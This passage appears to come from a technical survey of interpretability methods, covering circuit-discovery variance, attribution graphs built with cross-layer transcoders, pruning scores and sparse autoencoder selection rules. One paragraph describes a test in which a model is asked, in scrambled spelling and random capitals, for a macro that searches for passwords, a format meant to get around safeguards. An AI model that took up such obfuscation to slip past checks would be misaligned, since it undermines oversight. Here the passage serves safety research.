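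Some of the instability comes from the estimates and can be reduced. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) modify integrated gradients to weight each step's gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before, often more, and were about as faithful. Wu et al. also attribute most of the extremely bad faithfulness scores on single prompts to how the metric is defined.

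Circuits still differ between prompts when importance estimates improve. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from one group shared almost no edges with circuits from the other. Averaging over templates before applying a threshold can therefore discard a mechanism that the model relies on. For example, an edge with an effect of 1.0 on one template in ten and no effect on the rest averages 0.1, so it ranks below an edge with an effect of 0.2 on all ten. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in endless ways.

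*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that edges appearing in the circuits for every group of inputs were much more stable than edges specific to one group, which appeared in only one or two of three random draws of the data. The circuits may thus have a stable core of edges, while the rest change from draw to draw. Méloux and colleagues also allow for this possibility, since the Jaccard index gives every edge equal weight, regardless of its importance.

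However, a stable core may reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examined six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each prompt, its researchers kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of units, then defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the units and once with individual neurons.

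| Measure, using integrated gradients | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but almost interchangeable between tasks, while circuits of neurons were specific to a task but changed from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions as zero ablation. A small test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B gave results much like those for neurons.

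The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave head-and-MLP circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while integrated gradients applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLPs. These MLPs may do general work that every task needs, in which case the overlap reflects the model rather than a flaw in the method. Either way, an MLP's high score on one task is weak evidence that it does anything specific to that task.

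### How large a subgraph must be

Most circuit studies measure a narrow contrast, such as "are" against "is", and a small circuit can reproduce that contrast while losing much else. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model is needed to reproduce its whole next-token probability distribution. The study used ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

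Their method, s-Trace, needs no corrupted prompt. It scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, as a share of the total size of all vectors entering the same node. The search begins at the final layer of the last token and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the part already chosen, until it has s edges. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compare the output with the full model's.

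About 0.1 percent of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely next token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a 100-token passage has about 5 million edges, so this core has about 5,000. With 1 percent of the edges, the subgraph recovered the top 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. Recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges, and each one added little. The core consisted mostly of edges in the early and early-middle layers, and later layers supplied most of the refinement.

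A circuit that gets the top answer right can therefore leave out much of what affects the probabilities of other answers. Subgraphs had to be larger when the model was uncertain (an average correlation of 0.22) and when the most likely word was rare.

These percentages are upper bounds, because a better search might find smaller subgraphs that do as well. The side effects of zero ablation could also make the necessary subgraph look larger than it is. Kervadec and colleagues tried a less disruptive way to remove attention edges and got consistent results. They also assume that large vectors matter more than small ones. Ranking edges by vector size worked better than the alternatives they tried, such as ranking by direction, but this does not show that small vectors are unimportant.

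### Interference weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured importance more directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, keeping the prediction error as a separate term. This let them write out the direct connections, called virtual weights, between the model's tokens, positions, features and output logits. There are about 331 million virtual weights, far more than the model has parameters, because every pair of units gets its own weight, while in the real model all pairs share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions.

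Sharing so little space forces the model to have some connections that training never favored. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. To find these weights, they measure each weight's effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight changes the output probabilities. Helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's prediction loss, so a negative value means that the model predicts better without the weight.

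The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", as if to complete a word. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It seldom has much effect because other paths outweigh it. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. A researcher who kept the largest weights would still put "utions" at the top of the diagram.

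Size is sometimes a good guide to whether a weight is helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to pieces of Chinese characters and are quite helpful. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size, so a size threshold can't show whether the weights it keeps are helpful. Effectiveness is a better guide. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so no cutoff on effectiveness could separate them.

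Turner and colleagues then deleted weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1 percent on average. Removing 85 percent raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Removing 99 percent, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made performance much worse.

The first of these results strongly supports the view that small signals are noise. Removing well over 200 million connections at once has almost no effect on the predictions, so they do not add up to anything important, unlike the hundred small contributions in the invented example. Some of these connections are worse than useless, and a diagram without them would show more accurately what the model has learned.

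The same study also supports the view that small signals include real computation. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average. Many of those were barely helpful, but Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90 percent of the total helpfulness would still take 2.43 percent of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of single weights and ignore how the weights interact.

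A threshold can safely remove most of the connections if it ranks them by their measured effect on the output, but what remains is still far too large to read. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much, and suspect that the units are the problem. Connecting every word-ending token to every word-beginning token takes a huge number of weights, but connecting a "word ending" unit to a "word beginning" unit might take only one. Nobody has found such units for this model, and measuring the helpfulness of every weight took too much computation even at this size.

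## Attribution graphs and what pruning removes

Turner and colleagues could write out every connection in a one-layer model, but a full-sized language model has far too many. In the method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025, the researcher studies one prompt at a time and draws only the features that are active on it. Pruning then hides most of this attribution graph. The researcher can restore what pruning hid by changing a threshold, but this doesn't recover the parts of the computation that earlier steps left out.

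### Replacing the MLP layers

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which stands in for all of the model's MLP layers together. A per-layer transcoder, like the one that Turner and colleagues used, covers only one. In a CLT, each feature still takes its input from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

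ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that those features add at layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for using features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5 percent. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token, has an error of 21.7 percent. CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, and both did much better than raw neurons with activations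 above a cutoff.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the real MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions and call the result a replacement model. An error at one layer changes the inputs to the next, so errors can compound. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same top token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence.

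A 50 percent match is not enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token position, they add back the CLT's reconstruction error as a fixed vector. They also hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The attention patterns determine how much each token position draws on each earlier one, and the normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer.

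Adding the errors makes the local model's output match the original model's exactly, however poor the dictionary is. If the real MLP output at some position is (3, 1) and the CLT predicts (2, 2), the error is (1, −1). If the CLT predicted (0, 0) everywhere, the error here would be (3, 1), and the match would still be exact. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

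### Edges, influence and pruning

Fixing the attention patterns and denominators makes the interactions between features linear. Each feature's input, before its own activation threshold, is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely output tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

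edge = (activation of s) × (virtual weight from s to t)

The virtual weight from s to t sums all the paths between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, excluding paths through other MLPs. If s has an activation of 3 and the virtual weight is 0.4, s contributes 1.2 to t. These edges are exact, whereas attribution patching only estimates such effects. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) notes that the edges are exact only if the attention patterns and normalization denominators stay fixed.

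Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which ones to show, the method measures how much each node influences the output along all possible paths. It first replaces every edge weight with its absolute value. It then divides the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence matrix is

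B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct edges, A² the two-step paths, and so on. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of B. If there are several likely output tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. Among the edges between those nodes, they keep the ones responsible for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This cuts the number of nodes tenfold and typically leaves one edge in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. Others have cut more edges. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*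 (2025), for example, uses thresholds of 80 percent for nodes and 95 percent for edges.

Because the method takes absolute values, keeping 80 percent of the influence is different from keeping 80 percent of the net effect. In the invented verb-choice example, the net effect was −0.5, but the absolute sizes total 7.5. Pruning to 80 percent keeps 6.0 of that total, made up of the three large contributions and fifty of the small ones. Their net effect is +1.0, so the pruned graph would still point to the wrong verb.

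### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which have no interpretation. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens and passes only through features.

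For example, an output might take 0.6 of its input from a feature and 0.4 from an error node, while the feature takes half of its input from a token and half from a second error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so the replacement score is 0.30. The other 0.70 comes from the error nodes, 0.40 directly and 0.30 through the feature.

The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. In this graph, that share is 60 percent for the output and 50 percent for the feature. With a weight of 1 for the output and 0.6 for the feature, the score is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.6, or about 0.56.

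The 18-layer model continues the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the graph from per-layer transcoders had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. Since completeness is nearly the same, the difference in replacement probably comes mostly from path length. If every node gets 80 percent of its input from non-error nodes, 64 percent of the influence remains after two steps back toward the tokens, and 41 percent after four. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

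The CLT graph's shorter paths may be partly an artifact. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT replaces them all with first-layer features that contribute to many later layers. This removes repetition, and the path no longer breaks when one feature is missing. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT graph misrepresents its mechanism. A better replacement score can therefore come with a less accurate account of the model's steps.

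When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the hidden nodes as errors, so the score falls as they prune. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one acronym prompt:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 loses only 0.04. Pruning from 55 to 27 loses 0.12, although it removes fewer than a third as many nodes.

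A sparser dictionary also gives a smaller graph, but with larger errors. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. It compared pruning with sparser dictionaries as ways to get a graph of a given size. The best results came from training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. Heavier pruning did worse, and so did training transcoders sparse enough to need no pruning.

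### What the graph cannot contain

Neither score measures what the method leaves out by holding attention fixed. A graph shows what information moved from one token position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", where the next word should be "Sally". Models solve such cases with induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has edges from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the earlier "Aunt" led the model to attend to "Sally". Older methods could explain this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward in this case.

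The omission is worse in a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)", and to the letter itself. It doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. The researchers looked further and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They presumably work by directing attention, which the graph treats as given. Such a graph could have very few error nodes, and so a high completeness score, even though it omits how the model identified the correct option, which is what a reader wants to know.

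A feature can also matter because it is inactive. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks a question. Features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress them, and the model then answers. To explain why the model makes up an answer, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. But the graph contains only active features, so it leaves out the tens of millions that are inactive on any given prompt.

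The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, and including features active on either prompt. This comparison works when the researcher already has an idea of what else the model might have done. When the researcher doesn't, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed.

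Error nodes are visible in the graph, but they have no incoming edges, so an important path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for an Office macro that searches for passwords. The model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the inputs to the features behind the refusal. They note that the prompt was unlike the CLT's training text, which makes poor reconstruction unsurprising. But requests written to get around a model's safeguards are often odd in this way, and they are among the cases a safety researcher would most want to explain. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the measured influence of error nodes among the statistics it uses to detect wrong reasoning steps.

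The absence of a feature is also hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the language model Haiku and looked for features that represent a rhyming word before the model begins the line that ends with it. They found such features in about half of the poems they tried. In the other half, either the model did not plan ahead or the CLT had no feature for the planned word.

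People discard more when they turn a pruned graph into a diagram. They select what looks interesting and group similar features into "supernodes" with labels such as "Texas". Some grouping is hard to avoid, because features are often narrower than the concept a reader has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The researchers do not score the finished diagrams, because these often omit dull but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a prompt is about arithmetic. A reader therefore doesn't know how much of the output a diagram accounts for.

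### Testing the mechanism

If a graph is right, changing a feature in the original model should have the effects the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and measuring the effect on later features. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that they ranked the pairs of features identically. Influence scores also predicted how much the output changed when a feature was switched off, and did so better than two simpler measures, the feature's activation and its direct edge to the output.

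Part of this agreement is built into the method. Suppose the graph shows that feature A raises B, which raises C. Turning A down will lower B almost automatically, because the experiment keeps attention fixed and uses the same weights that determine the edge from A to B. It is more informative to check whether C and the output also change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

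One such experiment used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku's graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin", alongside a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because the researchers changed only the state and the model supplied the matching capital.

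The interventions often have to be surprisingly strong to change the model's answer. Setting features to zero was frequently not enough, so the researchers pushed them to negative multiples of their normal values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture only part of the mechanism, even when they play the expected role. The rest would be in the error nodes or in features they left out of the group. Backup parts like those in an OR gate could have the same effect. In each case, something missing from the diagram would still support the original answer.

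In a broader test of the whole local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in it and in the original model, then compared the resulting shifts in later activations. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The squared difference between them was about 40 percent of the size of the original model's shift. Across other layers and kinds of change, the similarity after one layer was between about 0.6 and 0.8.

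The disagreement grows considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts. The researchers suspect the cause is the local model's fixed normalization denominators, which prevent it from rescaling a large disturbance as the original model would. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they did slightly worse at matching the direction of the shifts and much worse at matching their size. The test kept attention fixed in both models, so it did not check how attention is computed, which the graphs omit altogether.

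Experiments like the one about Dallas can succeed despite these results because they are less demanding tests. They change several related features at once, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and usually apply the change up to whichever layer gives the largest effect. A graph can pass such a test while being wrong about many individual links. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

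Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they write that even in those, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate measures how often the researchers were satisfied rather than how accurate the graphs were, but the graph of a new prompt will probably look less clear than the published ones.

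### Replications and open tools

Other groups have reproduced the main results on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free implementation for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44 percent. After they reversed the "Texas" features and amplified the "California" ones, "Austin" fell to 9 percent and "Sacramento" led with 30 percent. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the procedure to models that generate images.

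The joint replication confirmed that CLTs generally give higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, meaning that more of the influence in their graphs runs through features. In GPT-2 this held even with equal numbers of parameters, although the per-layer versions were not dramatically worse. In one experiment, the researchers trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score unexpectedly fell too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

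The replication also found a limit that error nodes do not show. Other research had found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators describe this as shattering the geometry. A transcoder can reproduce the right output for each prompt without preserving how the model arranges numbers relative to one another. A graph of 57 + 39 also shows only how the model handled that sum, so finding a general method for adding would require comparing many graphs. They add that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits.

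*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 with open CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These CLTs explain 70 to 80 percent of the variance. Anthropic's CLT for its 18-layer model explains more, roughly 88 percent judging by its error, but had a lower replacement score, 0.61, on the telephone prompt. The models and prompts differ, so the scores don't show which CLT is better.

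Scores can vary with the prompts even when the dictionary stays the same. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, and the reason is still unclear. Draye and colleagues found that training a CLT to maximize the replacement score directly gave unstable and noisy results.

Influence may not be the right quantity to prune by. Hanna and Ameisen studied this indirectly in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. The larger models have features for "accountant" that are active before the article. Only a small share of the graph's influence passes through these planning features, even when the model gets the article right. Yet setting them to zero made the models worse at producing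 "an", and multiplying them by five greatly improved results on examples the models had failed.

Hanna and Ameisen think that much of the influence passes through features that represent the need for an article and raise the logits of "a" and "an" alike. These features contribute a lot to the output but don't affect which of the two words the model favors. Circuit-tracer can trace the difference between two logits instead of a single logit, which would largely remove features that raise both equally from the graph.

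In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) found something similar for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. The pruned graph had 1,182 features. Their program measured how each feature responded to a few related prompts and used the responses to sort 458 of the features into eight labeled groups. The grouped features had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A version made by hand, with 21 features in five groups, scored 0.70 and 0.30.

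Birardi and Paulo then tried to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about cities in the other 49 states. They suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those from the Dallas graph, without holding attention fixed. This worked for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the handmade groups for Dallas, and none with random features. The handmade diagram therefore still contained nearly everything needed to change the answer, despite a replacement score of only 0.30.

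For comparison, Birardi and Paulo also ignored the labels and used the features with the most influence on the output. Even with about 100 features at a time, this worked for only 6 states. The automatic groups had less total influence than these features but were far better at controlling which capital the model named. Pruning by influence can therefore keep features that support any plausible answer while removing some of those that determine which answer the model gives.

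## How sparse autoencoders choose which features fire

An attribution graph can include only the features that are active on a prompt, so much of the selection happens before any pruning. A sparse dictionary's rule for choosing the few active features on each token determines how much of the activation ends up in the reconstruction error, and it also affects what those features mean.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

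An SAE's encoder gives every feature a score, its pre-activation. A selection rule σ turns these scores into feature strengths, most of them zero:

z = W(x − b) + c

f = σ(z)

Here z is the list of pre-activations. W has one row of weights for each feature, and c has one bias, a constant that raises or lowers that feature's score. The decoder then uses the strengths in the formula given earlier, x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b. Training adjusts W, c, the directions v and the vector b to minimize

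loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of each v at 1. Otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen each v to match, which would lower some penalties without changing the reconstruction.

Early SAEs used a substitute for L0, the number of active features, which is the obvious choice for S. L0 changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient.

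### ReLU and shrinkage

The substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths. These SAEs use the ReLU as their selection rule:

f = max(0, z), with S(f) = f₁ + f₂ + …

The L1 penalty depends on how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with one feature of true strength 1 and λ = 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, so the trained SAE's value for the feature is half the true strength, an error called shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* shows that the penalty takes the same amount off every feature. In this example the amount is 0.5, so a feature of strength 5.0 loses a tenth of its value and one of strength 0.4 is set to zero.

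*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of ReLU. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when its concept is absent. Suppose five features have pre-activations of 5.0, 3.1, 3.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and only the first three concepts are present. ReLU keeps all five. Lowering every bias by 0.9 removes the two false positives, but it also reduces the other three activations by 0.9 each.

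### Gated and JumpReLU

Gated SAEs use one score to decide whether a feature is active and another to set its strength:

f = max(0, z_mag) if z_gate > 0, otherwise 0

The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate score, so it doesn't shrink the strengths. The gate and strength scores share their weights, apart from a scale factor and a bias for each feature. A yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so training penalizes the positive part of the gate score and adds a loss term for the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate scores alone.

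In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage. At many places in these models, they needed only half as many active features as ReLU SAEs for the same fidelity. When the researchers froze a ReLU SAE's directions and relearned only the strengths, the shrinkage went away, but most of the gap between the two kinds of SAE remained. The L1 penalty had apparently made the learned directions worse too. In a blinded rating of 342 features, gated features were about as interpretable as ReLU features, and possibly slightly more so.

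JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

A gated SAE with shared weights is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE. *Jumping Ahead* introduced a way to train the JumpReLU thresholds with an L0 penalty. On a single input, a tiny change in a threshold θ almost never alters the loss, so the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change, because some pre-activations lie very close to the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* estimates that change from the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ. Training then lowers a feature's threshold if firing near it improves the reconstruction by more than λ, the penalty for each active feature, and raises the threshold if the improvement is smaller than λ.

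λ is therefore the price of one active feature. A hundred small contributions that are each worth less than λ will all go, even if together they would change the model's output, as in the verb-choice example.

### TopK and BatchTopK

With either of these methods, researchers have to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) uses a TopK rule that sets L0 directly by keeping the k largest pre-activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. The rule needs no sparsity penalty, so it causes no L1 shrinkage. The table applies the rules to the five pre-activations above.

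| Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU, biases lowered by 0.9 | JumpReLU, θ = 2 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps 3.1 and drops the nearly equal 3.0, while JumpReLU keeps both. If the three real features are perpendicular, the one TopK drops accounts for 21 percent of the activation's squared length (9.0 out of 43.6). Under TopK, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' scores. If the 3.1 fell to 2.9, the 3.0 feature would become active without any change in its own score. JumpReLU can also miss real features, because its threshold would drop the 0.9 and the 0.4 even if they were weak but real.

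TopK training also uses the reconstruction error to revive dead features, which have stopped firing altogether. Large dictionaries can have many of these, up to 90 percent of all features in some of Gao and colleagues' runs. An extra loss term trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed. With this term and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7 percent of the features were dead in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4.

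With a fixed k, TopK keeps the same number of features for every token. Suppose a second, simpler token has pre-activations of 4.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK keeps the 0.3, which is probably a false positive, but drops a 3.0 from the first token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. For these two tokens it keeps 5.0, 4.0, 3.1 and 3.0, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one.

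In a trained BatchTopK dictionary, the number of active features ranged from one to more than 80 per token. Very few were active on the marker that opens every text, presumably because it contains little information. Whether a feature fires shouldn't depend on which other texts are in the batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the ranking with a single threshold, which makes the result a JumpReLU SAE whose features all share one threshold. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also reconstructed them better than JumpReLU, but on Gemma it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the smallest setting, k = 16.

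*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) makes the shape of the selection function trainable too. This adds only 20 parameters to an existing SAE, and it improved reconstruction at the same L0 in three language models.

### When the budget is too small

A dictionary can reduce its error by mixing concepts together, so it can be a mistake to treat a smaller error at the same L0 as better, as these comparisons do.

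Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever A is present, B is present half the time, and the budget allows one active feature for the two of them. A feature that points along A leaves a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.5. A feature that points along two parts A and one part B leaves an error of 0.2 in both cases. Training therefore pushes the feature toward the mixture, even though the mixture represents neither concept. *Feature Hedging* (2025) found the same pressure in dictionaries with too few features in total.

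Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with artificial activations built from known features. In one test, two of five features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. One of the five features tended to occur with the other four, and the SAE's versions of those four each gained a small component of it. When the correlation was negative, so was the component. In a language model, this could put a small negative "Harry Potter" component into a feature for French poetry, because the two rarely occur together.

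In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so training won't settle on it, wherever training starts.

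A sparse autoencoder can therefore omit a concept even when its reconstruction error, ε, is small. When a concept doesn't fit into the sparsity budget, part of its signal remains in ε and part goes into features with other labels. Measuring ε doesn't detect the second part.

Too large a budget also produces mixed features, although many of the others stay correct. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b by finding the L0 below which feature directions rapidly become more similar to each other, a sign of mixing. This L0 was about 200, and the features were also best at detecting known concepts there. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough because the similarity curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range. A single L0 may also be too high for some features and too low for others.

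### Features that stay silent

A sparsity penalty can also distort features when the reconstruction is perfect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma SAE feature that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word is active instead.

This happens because one concept implies the other. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can represent it with two active features, "starts with S" and "short". It can also add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the "starts with S" feature off. Both give the same reconstruction, but the second uses one active feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

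Experiments confirmed that the model uses the absorbed signal. In a task where the model had to name a word's first letter, removing the "short" feature had a far larger effect on that token than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the "starts with S" direction was taken out of the feature before the feature was removed. That direction was only a small component of the "short" feature, but the feature was so strongly active that it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" signal as the general feature normally does.

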